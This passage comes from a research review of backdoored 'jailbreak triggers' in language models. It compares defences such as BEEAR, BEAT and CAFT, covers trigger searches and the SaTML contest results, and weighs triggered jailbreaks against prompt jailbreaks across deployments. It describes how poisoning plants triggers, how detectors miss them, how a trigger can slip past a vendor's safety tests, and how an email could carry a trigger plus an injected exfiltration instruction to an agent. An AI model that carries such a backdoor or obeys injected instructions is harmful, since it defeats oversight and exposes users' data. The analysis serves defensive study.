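Realignment probably succeeded where BackdoorLLM's fine-tuning failed because of the training data, but the two studies used different models and probably different judges. Fine-tuning two copies of the same backdoored model, one on Alpaca pairs and one on refusals, would show whether the data made the difference. CROW's results don't fit this explanation neatly. It nearly removed one backdoor, weakened another and had no effect in BackdoorLLM, so its success seems to depend on details of the attack.

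The long-trigger result also conflicts with earlier work. Cao and colleagues designed that attack to survive realignment, and *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cited it as part of its evidence that additional safety training doesn't remove such backdoors. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, realignment removed most of this one. It had much less effect on the reproduction of Anthropic's sleeper agents, lowering the attack's success rate only from 93.2% to 92.0%. BEEAR and pruning each cut that rate to 0.0%, and CROW cut it to 59.5%.

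Zhang, Sun and colleagues' own attack, designed to withstand defences, kept over 96% success on Llama-3.1-8B after every defence in the table.

Suppressing the backdoor required realigning the model for longer, which reduced its general ability as measured by MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Realignment | Triggered ASR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 47.2% |
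| 3 epochs | 98.1% | 42.3% |
| 5 epochs | 85.6% | 41.8% |
| 7 epochs | 4.3% | 38.1% |

More than half of the nine-point loss came in the first three epochs, when the backdoor was still intact. A real defender would also have trouble knowing when to stop, because only somebody who has the trigger can measure the first column. The defender would see the test score falling but couldn't see any effect on the backdoor.

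Pruning half the weights cut the same attack's success rate to 0.9%, but the model's MMLU-Pro score fell to 21.8%. In BackdoorLLM, pruning half the weights left the jailbreak backdoors with a success rate of 85.66%. The results may differ because the papers judged success differently. Rambling from a damaged model would not count as a successful attack under Zhang, Sun and colleagues' strict test, but it would count under a search for refusal phrases, which BackdoorLLM may have used.

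### BEEAR and an imitation of the trigger

A defender facing a possible jailbreak backdoor doesn't know the trigger, but does know what the attacker wants. BEEAR is built on that knowledge.

Zeng and colleagues began with six models whose backdoors differed in their triggers and in how the attacker planted them. In each, they compared activations at the ninth of 32 layers for the same prompts with and without the trigger. The trigger shifted the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. They saw this in a projection that keeps only the directions of greatest variation, which may make the shift look more uniform than it is.

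If the trigger acts like one fixed shift, a defender can look for the shift instead of the words that cause it. The shift should be easier to find, because it is a list of numbers that ordinary optimisation can adjust gradually, while a search for the trigger phrase has to deal with a vast number of word combinations.

BEEAR alternates between two steps. Let $x_i$ be one of $N$ harmful requests, $y_i^{s}$ a refusal, $y_i^{h}$ an unwanted reply (in practice just the word "Sure"), and $F_\theta(x, \delta)$ the model's output when the defender adds a shift $\delta$ to its activations. The first step finds the shift that best makes the model comply:

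$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta), y_i^{h}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta), y_i^{s}\big)\Big].$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when a given reply is likely, so a shift does better under the formula if it makes "Sure" likely and the refusal unlikely. The same shift $\delta$ has to work on every request.

The second step keeps that shift in place and trains the weights to refuse anyway, while also training on ordinary prompts $x_j^{p}$ with good answers $y_j^{p}$ so that the model stays useful:

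$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*), y_i^{s}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_j^{p}), y_j^{p}\big).$$

The defender then looks for a new shift that breaks the updated model and repeats the process until the model's score on a separate usefulness test levels off.

Realignment trains the model on harmful requests that it already refuses. BEEAR finds a shift in the model's internal activations that pushes it towards compliance, then trains it to refuse while that shift is applied, which is closer to what happens when the real trigger appears. The shift can differ from the one the attacker's trigger causes, as long as it switches refusals off, and training against several such shifts may also protect the model against the attacker's.

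Zeng and colleagues tested a defence called BEEAR on eight backdoored models. It cut the success rate of backdoors planted through RLHF from over 95% to under 1%. For a reproduction of the sleeper agent that writes insecure code, the rate fell from 47% to 0%. They report that the models lost no helpfulness.

The results on RLHF backdoors did not hold up in the later re-run. Zhang, Sun and colleagues applied BEEAR to one of Rando and Tramèr's poisoned models, and the attack's success rate with the trigger present rose from 26.9% to 38.9%. Zeng and colleagues had also used models from that project, but they measured a success rate above 95% before any defence. The two teams evidently defined success differently, so their figures after defence aren't comparable either.

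BEEAR requires the model's weights and a description of the unwanted behaviour. That description is easy to write for a jailbreak backdoor, but for sentiment steering the defender would have to guess which person or company the attacker chose. BEEAR may therefore suit the removal of refusals better than some of the targets that other defences handle easily.

### BEAT and a request the model should refuse

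Companies often use a model through a text interface, without access to its weights. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, designed a defence called BEAT for this case. It leaves the backdoor in the model and is meant to detect prompts that contain the trigger as they arrive.

Older detectors look for the fixed output that a trigger produces, but a jailbreak backdoor has none. Yi and colleagues instead checked whether refusals disappeared, since refusals look alike whatever the request.

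One defence adds each incoming prompt to the end of a probe, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. If the prompt has no trigger, the model still refuses because of the probe, and a harmful prompt gives it a second reason to refuse. If the prompt contains the trigger, the refusals switch off and the model often answers the probe.

With $M(\cdot \mid p)$ as the spread of replies to the probe $p$, BEAT flags a prompt $x$ when

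$$D\big(M(\cdot \mid p),\, M(\cdot \mid p + x)\big) > \epsilon,$$

where $D$ is a distance between two sets of replies and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. To estimate $D$, BEAT collects several replies with and without $x$, keeps the first ten or so words of each, and turns them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then finds the cheapest way to match one set to the other.

Suppose BEAT collects ten replies to the probe alone and ten to the probe with the tested prompt added, and the distance between a refusal and an acceptance is 0.8. The model refuses the probe alone all ten times. With a harmless prompt added, it refuses nine times and accepts once, so $D$ is about $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. With a triggered prompt added, it accepts seven times, so $D$ is about $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$. Any threshold between 0.08 and 0.56 separates the two prompts.

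The probe has to be a harmful request that the model nearly always refuses without the trigger, because otherwise the trigger would have few or no refusals to remove. Testing for a backdoor that causes refusals would presumably require a harmless probe that the model refuses only when the trigger is present.

Yi and colleagues tested BEAT against eight attacks, three that poison SFT and five that poison RLHF, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and report an average AUROC above 99.6%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one, so random guessing gives 50%. BEAT also detected prompt jailbreaks, with an average AUROC above 96%. Yi and colleagues regard a suffix or template that unlocks many requests as a kind of natural trigger.

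Zhang, Sun and colleagues got much worse results. They set the threshold so that BEAT wrongly flagged 5% of clean prompts and measured the share of triggered prompts it caught:

| Backdoor | Probes from AdvBench | Probes from a second set |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Long trigger, Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| RLHF poisoning, Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 5.0% |
| Sleeper agent, Mistral-7B | 98.0% | 0.0% |

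The two teams used different measures, but that can't explain the gap. A detector that catches only 22% of triggered prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate has an AUROC of at most

$$0.05 \times 0.22 + 0.95 \times 1 = 0.961,$$

even if it catches everything at higher false-alarm rates. This is well below 99.6%, so BEAT performed differently in the two sets of experiments.

The probes are a likely cause. Drawing them from a different set cut the detection rate for the sleeper agent from 98% to zero. Yi and colleagues select their probes by checking how consistent the model's replies are, and a team that did this step differently could get a much weaker detector. BEAT also multiplies the computation for each prompt, since the model has to write several short replies before it answers the user.

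### When refusal backdoors are harder to suppress

BackdoorLLM's defences handled refusal backdoors far better than jailbreak backdoors. In June 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues reported the opposite.

They compared the sparse-autoencoder features of clean and backdoored copies of Qwen3-8B. For each of three backdoors (jailbreaking, the fixed message "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and the password lock), they listed the ten features that changed most. They treated the five features that appeared on at least two lists as the internal structure that backdoors share.

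Their defence, Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), removes the activity along the five shared features while the model is being trained on possibly poisoned data, so that the model can't easily learn a backdoor that depends on them. The defender doesn't need the trigger or any poisoned examples.

The jailbreak backdoor in Qwen3-8B had a triggered success rate of 95.00% with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.03% with CAFT. For a backdoor that gives harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country, the rate fell from 89.00% to 2.02%. Mahmoud and colleagues found refusal backdoors harder to suppress and suggest that they reuse parts of the network that the model needs for legitimate refusals and for following instructions. A defence that removed those parts would damage the model's normal behaviour.

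Several differences between the two studies could explain the reversal. Li and colleagues repaired models after the attack, while CAFT interferes with the attack as it happens, which requires the defender to run the training. CAFT also acts only on internal features and ignores the text of the reply, so it can't use the repetition of a stock apology, which makes a refusal backdoor easy for CleanGen to spot.

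The choice of features may also have favoured jailbreaking, because the three backdoors used to find them included jailbreaking but not refusal. Turning the five features down one at a time cut jailbreaking by 71% on average and refusal by 48%. The selection can't be the full explanation, because CAFT suppressed the country backdoor on Qwen3-8B, and that backdoor wasn't used to find the features either. Repeating the test with features chosen from refusal backdoors would show how much the selection matters.

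CAFT's effect on general ability is also uncertain. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this with MMLU, an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro, and found similar averages with and without CAFT (64.0% and 63.3% on Llama-3.1-8B). But the two larger Qwen models scored between 23% and 28% in every case, about what guessing would give on MMLU's four-option questions, so their scores can't show whether CAFT did any damage. The paper gives no MMLU scores for Qwen3-8B, the model with the largest published drop in jailbreaking.

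The shared features could also help detect triggered prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise these prompts from the features of the jailbreak backdoor alone, then tested it on other backdoors. On Qwen3-8B, it reached an AUROC of 0.895 on the refusal backdoor, about the same as on the jailbreak backdoor. On Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC on the refusal backdoor was 0.504, no better than guessing. It also did no better than guessing (0.523) on a sentiment backdoor that the attacker had planted in Qwen3-8B by editing weights.

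They also found a backdoor that doesn't use the shared features. They trained a model on examples that linked the year 2027 to Israeli topics, and it then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. Turning the shared features up or down had no reliable effect on this bias, and the two features that did control it concerned Hebrew text and Israel. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' view of the shared features as a switch between modes of behaviour, since the 2027 backdoor is a narrower association between subjects. On that account, jailbreaking and targeted refusal would both be mode switches, which makes it more puzzling that defences don't work equally well on both.

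### Looking for the trigger

A defender who suspects that a downloaded model has a backdoor could try to find the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested how hard that is. They trained a few hundred backdoored models. The post concentrates on backdoors that remove refusals or steer sentiment, in six open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows what behaviour to look for, but can't see the training data.

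They argue that the defender has to know the target, since models have many harmless habits that resemble backdoors. For example, a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:" gets a reply in Spanish, and nobody would want a detector to flag it.

To look for signs of tampering, Hughes and colleagues measured the size of the refusal direction at each layer in clean and backdoored models. The sizes were nearly identical in most cases. In three models, the backdoored versions had slightly lower values in the middle layers, but the gap was too small to use for detection. This is compatible with the finding that a trigger lowers a prompt's score along the refusal direction. That effect appears when the trigger is in the prompt, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to examine the model without it.

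They also tried brute force, adding about 12,000 random vocabulary tokens and a list of likely triggers to harmful requests, one at a time. The planted trigger had a high success rate in most of the poisoned models, but so did many other tokens, and in Qwen3-4B the real trigger ranked only in the middle. The poisoning had made the models easy to jailbreak with strings that nobody had planted. Such a scan can reveal that something is wrong with a model without identifying the attacker's trigger, and it could miss a trigger made of several words or a subject of conversation.

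The backdoors also left a trace on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. For both targets, accuracy differed from that of a clean fine-tune by between about −7.5 and +10 points. It hardly changed on three other benchmarks. Hughes and colleagues regard these backdoors as crude and expect a careful attacker to leave fewer traces.

Finally, they tested automatic search, which uses the model's weights to build a string that makes it comply. It found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. When they rewarded the search for changing the refusal direction, it found stronger jailbreaks but still no triggers. They did better with a method that measures how sharply a single token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. They reasoned that a planted trigger cuts refusal off from those weights, while an ordinary jailbreak only weakens the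 result. Combined with a measure of refusal, this method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

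## Is a triggered jailbreak a greater concern than an ordinary prompt jailbreak?

For most chat services today, a triggered jailbreak is not a greater concern than an ordinary prompt jailbreak, because skilled testers still find prompts that get past the safeguards. In July 2026, beating one leading model's safeguards cost only about $58. A planted trigger matters more when working prompts are expensive to find, or when the model has access to something a private copy would lack, such as a company's files.

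### What a trigger saves its owner

To use a prompt jailbreak, an attacker first has to find one that works. Rando and Tramèr present the trigger as a way to skip that step, since the attacker only adds one word to any request. The request also keeps its plain wording. Disguising a request can spoil the answer, as happened when Vicuna-7B translated harmful requests back into English instead of answering them.

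The trigger's universality gives it only a limited advantage, because some prompt jailbreaks are universal too, meaning that they work across a range of malicious requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The forbidden information extracted with these jailbreaks was almost as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

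Secrecy is a clearer advantage of a triggered jailbreak. A safety test of plain harmful requests will miss both kinds of jailbreak, but a red team (testers who act as attackers) can discover a prompt jailbreak by trying many prompts. They are unlikely to find a planted trigger this way, and Hughes and colleagues' first automatic searches did not find one. A developer could therefore fix every weakness its red team found and still release a model with a working backdoor.

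A developer that learns of a prompt jailbreak can block it or train the model to refuse it, and the Institute attributes part of the recent progress in safeguards to faster discovery and repair. But nobody will report a trigger that only its owner knows. Further safety training may still remove the backdoor by accident, although some backdoors survive it. If the trigger leaks, the developer can block that exact string with a simple text match, which is easier than blocking a role-play prompt that users can reword indefinitely.

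### What the attacker has to do first

A backdoor attacker needs access to the model's training and, later, to the finished model, whereas a prompt jailbreak requires only access to the finished model. Getting enough access to training can be difficult, at least for an annotator, who would have to mislabel about 5% of the human feedback data. The attack also depends on the developer keeping the poisoned data and releasing the model trained on it.

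A trigger also works only on one model and the copies made from it, while prompt jailbreaks can transfer between models. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, describes attacks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that transferred directly to frontier systems. The trigger "SUDO", by contrast, had no effect on Rando and Tramèr's clean model.

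Some safeguards work outside the chat model. Anthropic uses safety classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring alongside safety training for Claude Fable 5, released in 2026. A classifier is a separate AI system that detects and blocks dangerous exchanges. One that reads the output has the same chance of catching burglary instructions whether the attacker got them with a planted word or a clever story, because the instructions read the same either way.

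Someone using a trigger may even be easier to catch than someone using a prompt jailbreak. Many prompt jailbreaks disguise the request, for instance with coded language or odd spellings, as Kumari describes in *Explained* (2026). A triggered request is still written in plain words, so a classifier that reads prompts can detect it. Tampering with the chat model doesn't affect this classifier unless the attacker has also poisoned the classifier's training. The UK AI Security Institute's prompt jailbreaks had to get past whatever filters each company ran, whereas the backdoor experiments tested the chat model alone.

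### A contest between planted and searched strings

The most direct comparison comes from a competition that Rando and colleagues ran in 2024 at SaTML, a machine-learning security conference. They made five chatbots, each with a different trigger, from LLaMA-2-7B by poisoning RLHF. They poisoned 25% of the data, five times the share Rando and Tramèr had found sufficient, to ensure strong backdoors.

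Entrants received the five models, a public set of questions and a clean reward model that scored how safe an answer was. For each model they had to submit a string that made its answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. The organisers tested the strings on a private set of 2,300 entries, $\mathcal{D}$. With $f_j$ for the $j$-th model, $\tau_j$ for the submitted string and $r$ for the reward model, a team's score was

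$$\sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{D}} r\big(q,\, f_j(q+\tau_j)\big).$$

The score is the sum of the average rewards on each model, and a lower score means more harmful answers. The competition received 12 valid submissions. The table lists the three prize-winning entries and the two baselines.

| String added | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
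| Planted triggers | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| First place | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Second place | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Third place | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |
| None | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |

No entrant matched the planted triggers overall, even with the models' weights, the reward model and months to work. The planted triggers had the lowest total, and their owner did not have to search for them. Most entrants did far worse than the winners, and five of the 12 had totals above zero. Rando and colleagues conclude that a planted trigger gives a strong upper bound on how badly a model can behave, and suggest using such triggers to find dangerous capabilities and remove them.

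The same scores also support the opposite case. Planted triggers lowered the total by 49.7 points, from 12.0 to −37.7, and the winning strings lowered it by 45.4 points, or 91% as much. Nearly all of the 4.3-point difference came from model 1. The second-placed team achieved 84% of the triggers' effect with a compute grant of 500 Swiss francs, enough for about a hundred hours on one high-end processor. If a few hundred francs can buy most of a backdoor's effect, an attacker who already has the weights has little reason to plant one.

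On model 4, the winning team's string produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger, and the two shared no tokens. Rando and colleagues write that this was the only such case, but their leaderboard contains another. The fifth-placed team scored −6.0 on the same model, compared with −5.2 for the planted trigger (lower scores mean more harmful answers). The planted trigger was therefore not an upper bound on one of the five models.

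How far this applies to a real defender depends on how the teams searched. The two best teams compared the five models with one another. Training changes the list of numbers that a model stores for each token, and it should change the lists for trigger tokens more than most. Because all five models started from the same base, a token whose numbers had changed unusually much in one model was likely to be part of that model's trigger. For four of the models, the winners used this to cut a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. The second-placed team recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark.

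Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have several sibling models poisoned with different triggers. The third-placed team did not compare models and got only 65% of the way, with almost no success on model 5. Even that team had help from harmful answers sampled from one of Rando and Tramèr's earlier poisoned models.

The contest also seems to have been harder than ordinary jailbreaking in one way and easier in another. The rules limited strings to between 5 and 15 tokens and banned any that contained instructions, which ruled out role-play and most of the prompts that people write by hand. But the poisoning seems to have made the models easier to disrupt. In a preliminary test, adding random strings lowered the total score from 12.6 to 4.2, about a sixth of the drop that the planted triggers caused. Rando and colleagues report no scores for the submitted strings on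 an untampered model, so some of those strings may have worked only because of the poisoning.

A low reward does not mean that an answer is useful. Rando and colleagues note that a model this small has very limited ability to give instructions for illegal activities.

### The price of a prompt jailbreak in 2026

Finding a prompt jailbreak has become much harder on some systems but hardly any harder on others. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but breaking the second took over seven hours and a new attack.

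That progress was concentrated in the systems and subjects that companies had worked hardest to protect. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, put the time needed at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Even the best-defended systems were still breakable in February 2026, when the Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against them.

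By July there were signs of a wider gap. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reports running several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models and estimating what an attacker with its toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical or cyber attacks.

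| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains; $24 for cyber attacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

FAR.AI describes these figures as optimistic because they assume an attacker who makes little effort. On some models, an expert who learned from each attempt could find ten times as many universal jailbreaks. There are also reports of jailbreaks for the two models without a price. AI Frontiers' 2026 article *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. It also reports that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 over an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak, days after the model launched. Anthropic has since made the model available again.

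The $14,000 price overstates the value of a trigger for one of the two strongest models, because it covers getting past every safeguard in the service. The UK AI Security Institute links the recent gains to real-time monitoring and quick repairs as well as to better safety training. A backdoor in the chat model would remove the refusals, but its owner would still have to get past the monitoring.

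### How a secret trigger would score on a severity scale

Two new rating schemes for jailbreaks help to separate the questions. They cover only cyber attacks, and both are provisional. Anthropic published a draft in 2026 that scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- *capability gain*, or how far the output takes attackers beyond the tools they already have,
- *breadth*, or how many different tasks the technique works on,
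- *ease of weaponisation*, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack,
- *discoverability*, or how easily an attacker can get hold of it.

The axes of both schemes apply readily to backdoors, though neither scheme was written with them in mind. Capability gain would be about the same for a trigger and a prompt that extract equally good answers from the same model. A universal trigger should score high on breadth and close to the maximum on ease, since its owner only has to add a word to the prompt. It should score near zero on discoverability, because hardly anybody could obtain it.

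The total would then be lower than for a public prompt that works equally well. This makes sense if the concern is how many people could misuse the model, but less so if the concern is the attacker who planted the trigger. Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise a rating when there is no quick fix, which could apply when a developer has evidence of a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger.

The second scheme comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The Forum released version 1.0 in November 2026 and was taking comments until 21 December. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scheme uses much the same four scores, and the capability gain score limits the others. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond what an attacker can get elsewhere therefore gets a low rating, however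 easy it is to use. Likewise, an attacker has little reason to plant a backdoor in a well-defended model if a model that can be broken for $58 provides the same information.

### Signs of use outside research

Prompt jailbreaks have already led a government to act, if the account of Claude Fable 5 is right. This literature contains no comparable episode for jailbreak backdoors, and as of January 2026 Reese and colleagues reported no hidden triggers of any kind in the wild. Researchers deliberately built the backdoored models in the studies above, and Rando and colleagues disclosed the triggers when they published their five.

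A real triggered jailbreak could easily go unnoticed. The owner of a trigger has no reason to report it. Someone who read the conversation afterwards would see a harmful request, an odd word and an answer, and might reasonably attribute the answer to a prompt jailbreak or an ordinary failure of safety training. Reese and colleagues found natural flaws in untampered models, which make it even harder to tell sabotage from accident.

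Researchers disagree about the danger partly because they have different stages of training in mind. Rando and Tramèr emphasised how well RLHF resisted their attack, and Chen and colleagues doubted that poisoning curated datasets was practical. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute said of the near-constant poisoning study in October 2025 that data poisoning may be easier than people had believed. But that study's pre-training experiments planted backdoors that produced gibberish. Its jailbreak backdoors came from fine-tuning, and outsiders usually have less access to fine-tuning data than to the open web. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people underestimate poisoning in general than that an outsider could remove a major chatbot's refusals.

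Reese and colleagues go further and call large language models a "security crisis", because triggers can be abstract ideas or conversational context and there are too many possible inputs to check. Their argument concerns all hidden behaviours in models that organisations take from third parties. It applies less to triggered jailbreaks, because the attacker usually has to return to use the trigger.

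### The answer for each kind of deployment

The balance between the two kinds of jailbreak depends on who runs the model, and on what the attacker could do instead.

| Deployment | Who could plant the trigger | The attacker's alternative | What the trigger adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed chat service | An annotator, a data contributor or an insider | A prompt jailbreak | Saves the search, but beats only the refusals |
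| Customer's fine-tuned model | The customer, or a supplier of its data | Removing the refusals openly | Gets the model past a safety test |
| Open weights that the attacker runs | The publisher | Stripping out the refusals | Nothing |
| Open weights that somebody else hosts | The publisher | Searching for a prompt on a private copy | Easier misuse of the host's hardware, data and tools |
| Agent that reads outside text | Anyone with access to the model's training | Hiding instructions in the text | May stop the agent refusing a harmful instruction |

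**A closed chat service.** Let $f$ be the chance that an attacker finds a prompt that gets through the whole service, and $q$ the chance that a planted trigger is present and gets through. If the two are independent, the backdoor raises the attacker's overall chance of success by

$$q(1-f).$$

If $q$ is 0.3, an invented value, and the attacker finds a working prompt 95% of the time, the backdoor adds 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5 percentage points, to the attacker's chance of success. If better safeguards cut the prompt success rate to 20%, the backdoor adds 24 points. The trigger matters more as prompts stop working, so a developer that has made progress against prompt jailbreaks has more reason to check its training data. These figures overstate the backdoor's contribution because they assume the two attacks succeed independently, whereas a filter that catches the output from a prompt jailbreak will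 tend to catch the same output after a trigger.

A trigger is most clearly useful when the attacker is a customer fine-tuning a vendor's model, because it hides the missing refusals from the vendor's safety tests. The customer could also try ordinary jailbreak prompts on the standard model, so a backdoor is worth the effort only where those have become difficult. The UK AI Security Institute warns that access to fine-tuning can create weaknesses that are hard to mitigate. A vendor that keeps its classifiers running on fine-tuned models limits what an attacker can get from either method.

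A company that buys training data can also be the victim of a backdoor. Suppose an insurance company trains its help desk model on a purchased dataset of model conversations, which the supplier has poisoned. The supplier could then get harmful answers from the help desk, but probably has easier ways to get them. Even harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals, and a small firm may run no filters. If an ordinary prompt works on the help desk, the trigger saves the supplier very little effort.

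A trigger is pointless when attackers run an open-weight model themselves, because anyone with a copy of the weights can remove the refusals. The Institute notes that they can also turn off any additional monitoring.

When a publisher releases a model's weights and another company runs them as a service, the host usually can't inspect the training data. Reese and colleagues designed their programme for this situation.

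The publisher, however, also has a copy and could remove its refusals. To get written instructions, that is simpler than sending a trigger to someone else's server, which might log it. Attacking the hosted copy makes sense only if it offers something more, such as hardware the publisher can't afford, or access to private documents or to software that acts on other people's accounts.

Prompt jailbreaks are a strong alternative to a trigger even when a host serves an open-weight model whose publisher planted a backdoor. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Any attacker can search for a jailbreak on a private copy, where the host sees none of the failed attempts, and then use it on the hosted model. The SaTML contest was similar. The best strings found there got 91% of the way to matching the planted triggers, although the winners also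 had the sibling models. The publisher's trigger would be a bigger advantage against a host that had done its own safety training and blocked the known prompts.

Hosts can reduce the risk from both kinds of jailbreak without knowing which they face. Reese and colleagues recommend filtering a model's inputs and outputs while it runs and watching for unusual behaviour. They also recommend checking where the model came from, which is the only one of these measures specific to tampering.

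When a model works as an agent that reads outside text, its owner may never see the text that sets off a backdoor, since the trigger can arrive in an email. Kumari notes that companies now use models to write code and to work inside internal systems, so a jailbreak can lead to data theft or unauthorised access as well as harmful text.

A jailbreak trigger only removes refusals, though, so it does nothing unless the model also has a harmful request to carry out. Suppose an agent that sorts a company's email reads a message that contains the trigger and an instruction to forward the customer list to an outside address. Removing refusals can make a difference only if the agent treats the instruction as one it should act on, even though the instruction didn't come from its user.

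Instructions hidden in text may also work on an agent that has no backdoor. The Institute analysed a public contest in which people attacked AI agents, and found that a model's general capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted. More capable agents therefore can't be relied on to spot such instructions. A backdoor would help the attacker when the agent treats the hidden instruction as a request and recognises it as harmful. The jailbreak experiments in earlier sections mostly put the trigger in the user's prompt, so they don't show how often a trigger inside an email would have this effect.

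A filter that looks for dangerous text is also a weaker safeguard here, because an email with a customer list attached contains no bomb-making instructions. Limits on what the agent's tools may do are more useful. If the company's software does not allow customer files to go to outside addresses, the email fails whether the attacker used a planted trigger or a persuasive prompt.
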